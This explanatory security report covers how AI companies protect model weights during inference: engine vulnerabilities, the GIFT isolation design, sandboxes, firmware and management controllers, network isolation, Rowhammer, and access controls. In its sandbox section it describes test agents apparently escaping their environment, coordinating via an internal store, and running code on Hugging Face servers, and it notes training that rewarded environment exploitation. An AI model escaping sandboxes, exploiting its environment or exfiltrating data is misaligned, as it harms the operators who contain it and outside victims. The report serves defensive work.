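Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway* describes two flaws in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies use to reach models from several providers. One let anyone with an account take over the gateway, and the other could expose the keys it stores for those providers. An attacker who takes over such a gateway can read prompts and run up other people's bills, but the gateway does not store model weights.

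The table gathers the main flaws.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Severity score | Repair | Use by attackers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton chain, including CVE-2025-23319 | Network access to the server, no login | 8.1 and 7.5 for two of the three flaws | Version 25.07, August 2025 | None reported | Wiz, The Hacker News |
| TensorRT-LLM message handling, CVE-2025-23254 | Access to an internal message port | 9.3 | Sender check, May 2025 | None reported | Oligo Security |
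| Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | Permission to start their own container on the host | 9.0 | Version 1.17.8, July 2025 | None reported | Wiz |
| vLLM video, CVE-2026-22778 | Network access to a server with a video model | 9.8 | Version 0.14.1 | None known on February 3, 2026 | MITRE |
| SGLang weight theft, CVE-2026-15978 | Network access to a server with no API key | 7.5 | Later release | Demonstration only | Action1 |
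| SGLang flaw used against NEAR AI | Not published | Not published | NEAR AI patched all its servers | Yes, November 2026 | The Block |
| DCGM Exporter, CVE-2026-47483 | Network access, no login | 8.2 | NVIDIA bulletin, July 2026 | None reported | Help Net Security |

### Do the laboratories have the same flaws?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-source software. The largest laboratories haven't published the engines that serve their frontier models or the flaws they have found in them. CVE numbers exist mainly to tell users what to patch, so a flaw in software that only one company runs rarely gets one. The absence of published flaws in private engines is therefore very weak evidence that they are safe.

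A private AI service can inherit flaws from public code. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 bug in ChatGPT's caching system that showed some users the chat histories of others. OpenAI traced the bug to an open-source library. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, is on a list of SGLang adopters that Oligo copied from the project's own page, but this doesn't show that xAI serves Grok with SGLang or that its servers were ever vulnerable.

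Private engines have some advantages, since outsiders can't study their source code and the company can put every engine behind a gateway. But private engines also decode files from strangers, pass messages between processes and change quickly. These conditions produced the flaws in open-source engines, so private engines probably have similar ones.

### Which defences protect the weights?

The defence that most directly protects the weights is to parse input in a process that can't read them. An attacker who took over the decoder with a malicious video would then reach only the requests passing through it. The decoder would send the engine only plain numbers in a fixed format, and the engine would check their size before using them. Triton and the pickle flaws show that if the channel between the two processes is too permissive, an attacker can use it to get into the engine. Separation also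 doesn't protect against flaws in how the engine handles correctly parsed requests.

Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions it needs. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) reports a Triton flaw that, combined with others, would let an attacker's code run as root, the account with full control of an operating system. An engine can answer questions without root access or permission to change the weight files or log in to other machines. Removing these permissions makes it harder for an intruder to spread or to return after a restart. But the engine needs to use the weights, so an intruder inside it can still read them.

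Small virtual machines are a stronger boundary than containers because each has its own kernel. An attacker who breaks out of a container through the host's kernel controls the whole machine, while one inside a virtual machine also has to get past the hypervisor. This protects other workloads on the host when an engine is compromised, but not the model that engine is running, since its weights are in the same virtual machine.

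Dedicated hosts run only one company's workloads, so no other customer shares the machine. This removes the usual way to exploit the Container Toolkit flaw, but malicious requests can still arrive through the gateway.

Signed images let a host refuse any container that the company's build system didn't produce. This stops an intruder from replacing the engine with an altered copy, unless the intruder can also access the signing key. But a signature doesn't show that the software packages in the image are free of malware. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes self-spreading malware that got into more than 170 software packages in the spring of 2026. A build system that included one of these packages would have signed the resulting image as usual.

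Fast patching closes known flaws, and restarting the servers need not take long. Suppose a company has 1,000 serving groups, restarts 50 at a time, and each restart takes 15 minutes. The whole fleet then takes

1,000 ÷ 50 × 15 minutes = 300 minutes, or five hours.

Testing the new version may well take longer than that. Shi and colleagues count about 7,500 changes to vLLM in a year, or roughly 20 a day, and 31 published flaws. Patching also can't help until someone has found the flaw and written a fix. Wiz and NVIDIA knew of an attack on Triton for 81 days before its users had a fix to install.

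Most of these measures limit what an intruder can do outside the engine, but the weights are inside it. Only the separate parser keeps a compromised program away from the weights.

### GIFT takes the GPUs away from the engine

Shi and colleagues, mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published a more radical design called GIFT in August 2026. GIFT treats the whole inference engine as hostile and gives control of the GPUs to a much smaller program, the GIFT monitor. The design is meant to keep each user's data separate from other users' data.

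They first attacked vLLM, using a known flaw to alter the function that finds each conversation's place in the key-value cache so that it always returned the first user's data. Two test users then introduced themselves to the model as Alice and Bob, and it greeted both as Alice. The stolen data stayed on the GPU until it appeared in Bob's answer, so security tools that watch the host's memory and files wouldn't have detected the leak.

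GIFT relies on the fact that the engine mostly decides where data goes and doesn't need to read it. It works in five steps:

1. The user's device turns the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with a key that only the user and the monitor have.
2. The engine batches and schedules the encrypted tokens as usual.
3. When the engine wants to run a calculation, it asks the monitor, which accepts only GPU programs from a list registered in advance.
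4. The monitor checks that the calculation wouldn't mix two users' data. If it passes, the monitor decrypts the tokens and starts the calculation.
5. The monitor encrypts each result with its owner's key before the engine gets it back.

The hard part is tracking which user owns which data in GPU memory without slowing the model down. An earlier system that tracked data on GPUs made programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. Shi and colleagues avoid this slowdown by working out in advance how data moves through each GPU program. They also record ownership by block of memory, since one user's data is usually stored together.

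The paper's example is a simple calculation on a batch of B conversations with H numbers each. The traditional method needs 7 × B × H tracking operations, while GIFT needs 2 × B + 1. For 8 conversations with 5,120 numbers each, GIFT needs 17 operations instead of 286,720. The monitor does this tracking on the host processors while the GPUs are busy with earlier calculations.

In tests on a server with eight NVIDIA A800 GPUs, GIFT reduced throughput by at most 4.1 percent with vLLM and 2.3 percent with DistServe, a research engine. It used about 1.2 extra processor cores and less than 130 MB of memory. A variant called GIFT-CC, which uses confidential computing to remove the need to trust the operating system or hypervisor, had an overhead of 10.7 percent in its worst test. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the overhead for a frontier model spread over many hosts is unknown.

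GIFT might protect the weights too. The monitor loads them into GPU memory and keeps the engine out of that memory, so an attacker who took over the engine could no longer reach them there. Shi and colleagues don't claim or test this protection, and an operator would still have to keep the weight files and their key away from the engine. The monitor has only about 5,600 lines of code, but it depends on NVIDIA's much larger driver and, in the ordinary version, on the hypervisor.

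Adopting it would also be awkward for an AI company. Engineers have to help write the tracking rules for each new kind of GPU program. And if prompts arrive encrypted, the gateway can't check them for misuse, so a company that wanted to keep its filters would have to move them inside the protected part of the system. That would add code to the part that most needs to stay small.

### Running the model's code somewhere else

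Many AI products now let the model write and run code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet or test a fix to a website. The company usually runs this code in a sandbox, an environment meant to stop the code from affecting anything outside it. The sandbox should be on a machine that holds no weights.

Attackers work hard to find flaws that let them run code on a serving host, but a sandbox on that host would let any user run code there through the model, as part of the service. A single flaw in the sandbox could then give that code access to the weights. An AI agent that escaped the sandbox might even find the weights of the model controlling it. If the sandbox is on a separate machine, an escaped program still has to cross the network and break into a serving host.

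Running the sandbox on a separate machine from the engine adds little overhead, because the two machines only have to exchange text and files. The sandbox machine shouldn't hold credentials for the weight store or the serving hosts, and the engine should treat everything the sandbox returns as untrusted input.

Sandboxes fail often enough to justify the effort. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes an Amazon service that runs AI agents' code and has a mode that was supposed to have no network access. Researchers at BeyondTrust found that the mode still allowed DNS queries, which turn website names into addresses. Code in the sandbox could hide data in the queries and receive commands in the replies. Amazon called this intended behaviour and told customers who needed full isolation to use a different mode.

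OpenAI had a much more serious failure in July 2026, when some AI agents it was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that an internal research prototype, never intended for release, was mainly responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents used an internal software store as a message board and then reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in it. They then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

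The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen models reach the internet from their sandbox in late May, and that the tests continued despite an alert in June. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A sandbox for such a model has to be able to stop a skilled attacker, even if every user is honest.

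The independent evidence covers only part of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Their 91-page report concentrates on how the agents worked together.

It isn't clear whether the agents reached any model weights. According to SC Media's summary, they accessed private repositories and credentials at Hugging Face and reached connected systems. The summary doesn't mention weights, but it doesn't rule out access to them either, because Hugging Face's private repositories can contain models as well as datasets. The 41 servers processed datasets, so they were not serving hosts.

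OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) reports that the company has deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off its researchers' access to it. OpenAI has also promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter restrictions on internet access and further control over who can reach its model weights. All of these would be sensible precautions even if the agents never came near any weights, so they don't show whether the agents did.

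## How are the management controllers and internal networks kept apart?

An operating system can enforce rules only on the programs that run on top of it. A server contains smaller computers that start before the operating system or run beside it, and someone who controls one of them can alter or replace it. Other machines can also reach a serving host's memory over the accelerator network without involving the host's operating system. The operator therefore has to secure these routes from outside the host's software.

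### The controller below the operating system

The baseboard management controller (BMC) has the widest powers of these small computers. Suppose an attacker gets administrator rights on one and restarts the server with altered startup firmware. The cluster's software treats the host as one that has come back after a fault. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in the largest AI datacentres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so one more restart would attract little attention. The host then fetches the weights and their key as usual. Because the attacker's code started first, it can hide from the host's security software and read whatever the engine loads.

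Eclypsium's *A Historic First* also lists cruder attacks, such as destroying a server by raising its voltage or restarting it repeatedly until someone goes to the machine in person. Eclypsium sells firmware security, and its language is alarmist in places, but a BMC is designed to give this kind of control over a server.

In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in MegaRAC SPx, the BMC software that AMI supplies to server makers. Anyone who could reach the BMC's management interface could take full control without logging in. According to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*, AMI gave the flaw a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. The Hacker News (2025) names HPE's Cray XD670, a server for GPU workloads, among the affected machines.

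AMI released a patch on March 11, 2025, but server makers then had to build it into their own firmware, and owners had to take each server out of service to install it. There was no sign of attacks then, but on June 25 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have used. Eclypsium says this was the first BMC flaw on the list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists the affected software as version 12 before 12.7 and version 13 before 13.5, and gives a repair deadline of July 16, 127 days after AMI's patch. The deadline binds only federal agencies. Neither Eclypsium nor NIST names a victim, so it is unclear whether anyone used the flaw against AI servers.

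### A separate network for administrators

An operator who hasn't patched a BMC can still keep attackers from reaching it. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, part of its requirements for companies that run AI clouds, says BMCs must be on a dedicated network that can't be reached directly from the internet or the operator's general network. Administrators have to connect through a bastion, a hardened server that is the only entry point to that network.

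NVIDIA accepts either physically separate cables and switches or a virtual network on shared switches. The virtual version is cheaper, but an attacker who takes over a shared switch may be able to cross from one network to the other.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management layer as "Tier-0", the class of systems whose compromise gives an attacker control of everything else. It also recommends monitoring the layer where possible and vetting firmware suppliers. This advice seems right, because an attacker who takes over a bastion protecting thousands of BMCs gains a route to all of them.

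*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also names the management network as one of the routes by which a thief could remove model weights. The BMC port in a DGX B300 runs at 1 gigabit per second, which is slow by datacentre standards, but at full speed it could send one terabyte (8,000 gigabits) in about two hours and 13 minutes. A real BMC would probably be much slower, but a thief could still copy the weights over a longer period if nobody noticed.

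Servers also commonly have an internal connection that lets the host's software communicate with its BMC. An intruder on the host could try to take over the BMC this way without going through the management network. That network should therefore give administrators access to the BMCs but block the BMCs from contacting each other, which they rarely need to do, so that a compromised one can't attack the rest.

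### Checking the firmware

Guo and Tomlinson say an attacker can alter a server's startup firmware after compromising the BMC or after renting a "bare metal" server, which gives the customer the whole machine without a hypervisor. They also count GPUs, network cards and storage controllers among the parts whose firmware runs below the operating system.

The two main defences both begin with a root of trust, which is hardware that must be correct for any later check to be reliable. In secure boot, each stage checks the digital signature of the next before running it. The root of trust checks the startup firmware, the firmware checks the program that loads the operating system, and that program checks the kernel. If a signature is wrong, the server stops booting.

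Measured boot keeps a record and stops nothing. At each step, the running program takes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the next one and sends it to a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip combines it with what is already there:

new record = hash(old record followed by the new fingerprint)

Software can add to this record but can't set it to a chosen value or remove an entry, so a malicious program can't erase the fingerprint that the previous program took of it. The TPM signs the final record, and another machine compares it with the expected value. If the key management system requires a match before it releases the weights' decryption key, a host with altered startup firmware can start but can't decrypt the model.

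A valid signature shows who made the firmware, but signed firmware can still have flaws. An attacker may be able to install an old signed version with a known flaw unless the server blocks downgrades. Neither signature checks nor blocking downgrades will detect an intruder who gets in after startup.

Coverage is a bigger problem, because the TPM and secure boot that NVIDIA requires on every platform mainly cover the host's own startup sequence. A DGX B300 has at least 32 parts with firmware, counting one BMC, one set of startup firmware, eight GPUs, two NVLink switches, ten network cards and ten drives. A fleet of 4,000 such servers has at least 128,000. Each type of part needs its own root of trust and a list of approved firmware versions, which the operator has to keep current.

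Eclypsium showed in 2019 that a customer could plant malicious BMC firmware on a bare-metal cloud server and that it would still be there for the next customer. NVIDIA now requires clouds to erase drives and memory between tenants and to reset the TPM and startup firmware. The requirement doesn't name BMC firmware, but it covers "any persistent or volatile memory", which could strictly be read to include the chip that stores that firmware.

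### Memory access between machines

In ordinary networking, the operating systems at both ends handle every transfer. The sender's kernel puts the data into packets, and the receiver's kernel checks its firewall rules, copies the data out and wakes the program waiting for it. This takes processor time and adds delay.

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets network cards move data straight between two machines' memories, including GPU memory. A program first registers a region of its memory with its network card and gives the other machine a key to that region. The kernels help set up the connection but don't handle the data, so the receiving host doesn't apply firewall rules to the data, log it or inspect it with security software. That host's card still checks the key, the address and whether the other machine may read or write there.

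Hosts in a serving group need to exchange partial results and sometimes key-value caches, but they don't normally need to read each other's weights. If each engine registers only the memory it uses for those exchanges, an intruder on one host can't use RDMA to copy the weights from the others. The intruder would first have to run code on those hosts, for instance through the flaws Oligo found in engine messages. Some systems send weights between hosts to speed up loading, so they have to register the weights too.

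Operators can also limit which machines can communicate. On InfiniBand, a network type common in AI clusters, a central program called the subnet manager assigns each host to numbered partitions. Every packet carries a partition number, and network cards drop packets from partitions they don't belong to. The number is only 16 bits long and is sent unencrypted, so it can't serve as a secret. Isolation therefore depends on switches that reject false partition numbers and on keeping tenants from accessing the subnet manager. On Ethernet, operators get a similar result by giving each tenant a virtual network.

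NVIDIA requires clouds to isolate tenants physically or logically, to filter all traffic, and to state which equipment enforces the rules and where. One option for enforcing them is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors, such as the BlueField-3. An intruder with root access to the host can delete rules in the host's own firewall, but can't delete rules on the DPU if the host has no administrator rights over the card. In a DGX B300, however, the accelerator network doesn't use the BlueField cards, so the switches have to enforce many of the rules there.

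Switches also have security flaws. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists fixes for three NVIDIA switch operating systems, including the one for GB300 racks. One flaw, in the Ethernet switch system Cumulus Linux, let attackers run code by exploiting the messages that neighbouring devices exchange about their links.

Inspecting the traffic would be a useful second check, but the Foundation for American Innovation found that accelerator networks have no points at which to do it. It compared widely used security standards, such as NIST's SP 800-53 and the SOC 2 audit, with the design of training clusters. The standards generally assume that the important traffic crosses the datacentre's outer boundary, whereas most of the traffic in a cluster stays inside. The foundation doubts that ordinary monitoring can keep up with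 it. In a DGX B300, the eight cluster cards can carry

8 × 800 gigabits = 6,400 gigabits, or 800 gigabytes, per second,

and an inspection device would have to read all of that for each host. The foundation recommends starting from SP 800-53's strictest set of controls and documenting where accelerator and management networks need something different. NVIDIA's requirements include a SOC 2 audit, so an AI cloud could pass it and still have nobody watching its accelerator network.

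### What encryption would cost

Encryption prevents someone who taps a cable or controls a switch from reading the traffic, which partitions don't do, and it uses little extra bandwidth. MACsec, a standard that encrypts one Ethernet link at a time, adds up to 32 bytes to each packet, which is less than 1 percent for a packet with 4,096 bytes of data.

Delay could matter more. With tensor parallelism, the hypothetical 80-layer model needs two exchanges between accelerators per layer, or 160 per token. If encryption adds one microsecond to each exchange, every token takes 160 microseconds longer, which is less than 1 percent of the about 24 milliseconds spent reading the weights from memory. At ten microseconds per exchange, the increase is nearly 7 percent. These figures are assumptions, and the actual delay depends on whether the cards can encrypt at full speed.

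NVIDIA requires encryption and mutual authentication for all traffic within, into and out of an AI cloud. Its example is mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity before they exchange encrypted data. Software on the host processors usually handles the encryption, but remote direct memory access (RDMA) bypasses those processors. An operator who wants both RDMA and encryption needs network cards that encrypt the data.

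InfiniBand's basic standard has no encryption, and NVLink traffic is normally unencrypted unless the operator turns on confidential computing on GPUs that support it. NVIDIA's document is a list of requirements, so it doesn't show how many clouds meet them. MACsec also leaves the data readable inside every switch, because each one decrypts it and re-encrypts it for the next link.

### What one tenant leaves behind

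Separate networks don't protect tenants from each other when they use the same GPU, either at the same time or one after the other. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI datacentres may divide accelerators between tenants to keep them busy. A tenant may then find the previous tenant's data in memory that wasn't cleared.

Clearing a GPU's memory takes little time. At full speed, an MI300X could overwrite all its memory in about 36 milliseconds, or perhaps twice that in practice. The safest time to do this is just before a new tenant gets the GPU, because a program that crashes can't clear its memory on exit. The GPU's small internal memories need clearing too, and NVIDIA's requirement covers both kinds. On a company's own dedicated hosts, leftover data passes only between the company's own programs, although one of those might be a less trusted experiment.

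### Bit flips in GPU memory

Rowhammer works because memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. Reading one row very often makes charge leak from the rows beside it, which can flip a bit before the chip next refreshes the charge.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card with GDDR6 memory and error correction switched off. The attack produced eight bit flips. Changing the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277. In the worst of 50 attempts, a single flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 80 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect.

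The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim. Operators can prevent this version of the attack by keeping tenants' data in separate memory banks, either by dividing the GPU's memory with NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature or by giving each tenant whole GPUs in confidential-computing mode. Turning on error correction also stopped the attack, but it used about 6.5 percent of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 percent.

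The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that three new attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, could give an attacker control of the host. They flip bits in the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's memory is. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory and found most of them vulnerable, but couldn't compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7.

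Error correction was still the recommended defence when *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defeated it on the same model of workstation card. The card's error correction repairs one wrong bit in a small block and detects two, but with three it can make the wrong repair and report nothing. Earlier attacks rarely produced more than one bit flip per block. GPUThor produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte with error correction off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer, so double and occasionally triple flips became likely.

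With error correction on, the attack caused about one unrepairable error an hour, and each one disabled the GPU until someone reset it. The attack also gave an ordinary program root access to the host, after about four days of preparation. One version worked even when the IOMMU, hardware that restricts the host memory a device can reach, was on. That version needs a triple bit flip, and Lin and colleagues found only one suitable case with error correction on.

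The attack was tested on a single-tenant machine. On a serving host with a vulnerable card, an intruder confined to the engine's container could use such an attack to take over the operating system. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued a security notice on August 21, 2026, but TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* found no patch.

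All of the successful attacks used GDDR6, and frontier models mostly run on accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The table separates the two.

| Test | Hardware | Memory | Error correction | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Off | 8 flips, one of which can ruin a model | Lin and colleagues |
| GPUHammer | A100 | HBM2e | Built into the memory chips | No flips seen | Lin and colleagues |
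| GPUThor | Four workstation cards, A4000 to A6000 | GDDR6 | Off | 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte | Lin and colleagues |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | On | Hourly crashes and root access to the host | Lin and colleagues |
| GPUThor | A30 | HBM2 | Not stated | No flips seen in 1 GB | Lin and colleagues |

*Understanding RowHammer Under Reduced Refresh Latency* (2025) cites studies that found HBM2 chips as vulnerable to Rowhammer as ordinary computer memory. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports a related effect in four HBM2 chips in a laboratory, but those chips went one to four seconds without a refresh, whereas memory in use is refreshed within tens of milliseconds.

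The error correction inside HBM chips may also have hidden single bit flips on the A100. GPUHammer and GPUThor didn't test HBM3 or HBM3e, the types used in current datacentre GPUs. A working attack on those would need new access patterns and probably several flips close together. GPU Rowhammer attacks went from producing eight bit flips to defeating error correction in little more than a year, so the negative results on HBM are only mildly reassuring.

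OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, advises operators to list their GPUs by memory type, start with shared GDDR6 systems, and check that error correction and the IOMMU are on. Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected memory errors, although in GPUThor's tests the counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors. An attacker who crashed DCGM Exporter, the monitoring tool with the 2026 flaw, could prevent operators from seeing that rise.

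### One host's allow-list

An allow-list names the connections a machine may make and blocks everything else. A serving host needs very few connections. The example below uses NIST's four zones and a model split across four hosts.

| Connection | Rule | What an intruder on the host can still do | What the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The gateway opens connections to one port, and the host only replies | Read prompts and alter answers | Contacting users or the internet directly |
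| Weight store and key service | The host may read one model's files | Fetch that model again | Reading other models or changing files |
| Peers | Only the three other hosts in the serving group | Attack those hosts and read the memory they have registered | Reaching other groups or training machines |
| Telemetry | The host may add records | Send false records | Reading or deleting other hosts' records |
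| Management | Only the bastion may contact the BMC and the DPU | Attack its own BMC through the internal connection | Reaching other BMCs or the administrators' tools |

Suppose a company has 1,000 such groups, or 4,000 hosts. On an open network, an intruder on one host could try to attack the other 3,999 directly, but enforcing the list limits them to three. The intruder can still read the weights in the compromised host's memory and smuggle data out in the model's answers. Only a cap on outbound traffic would slow that smuggling.

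Some of these rules need more than a network filter. NVIDIA asks cloud providers to filter traffic by source and destination address, source and destination port, and protocol. Such a filter can limit the host to the weight store, but it can't restrict which models the host requests there, so the store has to check permissions itself. The telemetry system also has to check permissions for reading and deleting data.

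The list also has to leave out conveniences that engineers tend to add, such as unrestricted DNS lookup. A host that can look up any domain name can leak data in its queries, as the Amazon sandbox did. A serving host needs only a few internal addresses, which the operator can write into its configuration.

The rules belong on the DPUs and switches and in the services that receive the connections, not on the host. An operator can test this by logging in to a spare host as root, turning off its firewall and trying every connection that the list forbids.

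## Who can get at the weights, and how is that restricted?

An engineer who logs in as root to test a spare host's connections can often also log in as root to a host in service, which is enough to read the weights. Allow-lists restrict machines, but people still have to release software, repair operating systems and replace broken parts. Those people could abuse the permissions this work requires, or an attacker could steal them.

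### Four kinds of permission

Query permission lets a person send prompts to a model and read its answers. Deploy permission lets a person choose which engine and which model run on a host. Administer permission lets a person change the host's operating system and settings, and read permission lets a person open the weight files or copy the weights out of memory.

People can get at the weights without explicit permission to read them. An engineer who can deploy any program can deploy one that copies the weights, and an administrator with root access can read them from the engine's memory. A company that counts only the people with explicit read permission will greatly undercount those who have access.

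Permission to query a model is much safer to grant than access to its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used it on Anthropic models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks they could also reach Mythos Preview. They took no weights, as a key of this kind lets its holder query the model but not open its files.

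The table lists the people and programs that could get at the weights. The job descriptions are typical and will differ between companies.

| Who or what | What the work requires | How it could lead to the weights | One way to restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Querying models and running experiments on them | An experiment can save the weights along with its results | Run the code on a separate system that returns only results |
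| Operations engineer | Releasing engines and diagnosing failures | Release an altered engine, or copy its memory while debugging | Require a second person's approval |
| Deployment system | Installing and starting engines on every host | Install an altered engine on all of them | Accept only signed images |
| Inference engine | Reading one model's weights | An intruder inside it has the same rights | Give it read-only access to that model alone |
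| Cloud administrator | Maintaining hypervisors, firmware and networks | Read a virtual machine's memory from outside | Remove logins to machines in use |
| Repair technician | Opening servers and replacing parts | Take a drive, or attach a device to a running server | Encrypt the drives and shut the server down first |
| AI agent | Whatever an employee asks of it | Use the employee's permissions for something else | Give it an identity of its own with fewer permissions |

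Researchers are the hardest group to restrict. Some of them need to fine-tune a model or examine its activations, which they can't do with prompts alone. If they submit their code to a separate system, somebody has to check that the code doesn't hide weights among the results, which slows down every experiment.

Technicians are easier to keep away from the weights. HBM loses its contents without power, so a GPU from a server that has been off for a while holds no weights. A drive keeps its contents, so its encryption key should be stored elsewhere. Debugging can also expose weights. When a program crashes, the operating system can save a copy of its memory for engineers to study, and if the program is an inference engine, that copy may contain weights. An operator can turn these crash dumps off or protect them like weight files.

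### A deployment, step by step

In a sound process for moving a serving group to a new version of the inference engine, no single person can run a new program on the hosts that hold the weights, and nobody logs in to those hosts. Each step also has some form of emergency access that can override it.

1. The company's build system compiles the reviewed code and signs the resulting image. This stops an engineer, or malware on the engineer's laptop, from installing an engine that nobody has reviewed. Permission to sign an urgent fix by hand would undo it.
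2. A second person approves the release after seeing exactly which image and which model will go to which hosts. This stops a single dishonest employee or a single hijacked account. It fails if the engineer on night duty may release software alone.
3. Each host proves its identity with a private key in its TPM. Software can ask the chip to sign a message but can't copy the key, so another machine can't request the weights in the host's name. Anyone with emergency permission to register new machines could register their own.
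4. The weight store gives the host a credential that covers one model and expires after, say, 15 minutes. A thief who finds it later in a log or a backup can't use it. A company that keeps a permanent spare credential, in case the service that issues them breaks down, has brought the risk back.
5. An automatic service starts the engine, which loads the weights without anyone logging in. Administrators then have no command line from which to copy them. A debugging mode would give them one, and so would the BMC's remote console.
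6. The host and the weight store send a record of each step to a logging service that a different team runs. The host's administrators can't alter those records, so they can't hide what they did. Anyone who can switch the logging off can still avoid leaving a record, so the service should raise an alarm when a host goes quiet.

The private key identifies the machine but not the software running on it, so a careful operator also checks the measured-boot record. Once the credential expires, it can't be used to read the weights from the store, but this doesn't protect the copy already in the host's memory.

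The last step should catch logging failures like one that Anthropic had. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of Anthropic's report, describes a setting that turned off bioweapon filters for Anthropic's data-labelling vendors from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged, so Anthropic had to search the stored conversations afterwards. The case did not involve weights, but one setting could just as easily disable both an access check on weights and its log.

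Approval by two people works only if the second person reads the request. Suppose an attacker controls one engineer's account, and approvers wave through one request in five without looking at it. If the attacker submits five requests, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67 percent.

Approvers should therefore report a suspicious request as well as refuse it, so that the attacker doesn't get five attempts.

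The one-in-five figure is invented, but careless approval is a real problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that when the company's coding agent asks employees to approve commands, their review is weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because harmful commands are so rare that people stop paying attention. Requests to read weights are much less frequent, which should help. To keep approvers alert, a company could send them harmless test requests that they should refuse, and count how many they approve.

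The company still needs emergency access, because if the service that checks identities fails, the engineers who could repair it may be unable to log in. The company can split the emergency credential between two people, keep it offline, alert the whole security team when anyone uses it, and rebuild the affected hosts from signed images afterwards. It should also count how often engineers need emergency access, because weekly use is a sign that the ordinary procedure doesn't work.

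### The controls that Anthropic describes

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the fullest public description of controls on access to model weights. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says it added more than 100 security controls. This is Anthropic's own account, and the public can't check how well the controls work.

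The most relevant safeguard is two-party control. An employee who needs access to weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The access expires automatically. This protects best against a hijacked account, since the thief would also need the physical key and a colleague's consent. It is weaker against two employees who conspire, or one who invents a convincing reason.

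Anthropic also uses program allow-listing, which means the operating system runs only programs on an approved list, usually identified by their hash or their publisher's signature. An employee who opens a malicious attachment is then much less likely to start the malware inside it. Anthropic claims only that allow-listing and its monitoring software together block "less sophisticated malware".

Anthropic describes the allow-list as a control on employees' devices. An operator could also use one on serving hosts, where it should be easier because each host runs the same few programs every day. But if the list includes a general-purpose tool such as Python, an attacker can often use it to run their own script. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the inference engine may not need to start a new program, since their code runs inside one that the list already allows.

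The third control is change management, the rules about who may alter important code. In repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes, a cryptographic signature on every change, and a named team responsible for the critical parts. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This is a reasonable aid to human reviewers, but if Claude also wrote the change, its approval shouldn't count as the second party's, because the same weakness could lead it to write a flaw and then miss it.

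Anthropic was fairly open about the gaps. Its plans included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", and outside auditors had already found ways to improve the original design. About 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range anticipated in its standard.

By February 2026, Anthropic had published a list of ten notable controls. Only approved devices can log in to systems containing weights, and a stolen credential doesn't work from an unapproved network location. Another control prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter, which guards against forgotten copies.

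Employees with privileged cloud accounts also have to authenticate again every hour. An hour is still a long time for a thief on a fast network. One terabyte is 8,000 gigabits, so copying it within an hour takes

8,000 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2.2 gigabits per second,

which is a small fraction of the capacity of one cluster network card. Short sessions therefore help most when the operator also limits outbound traffic.

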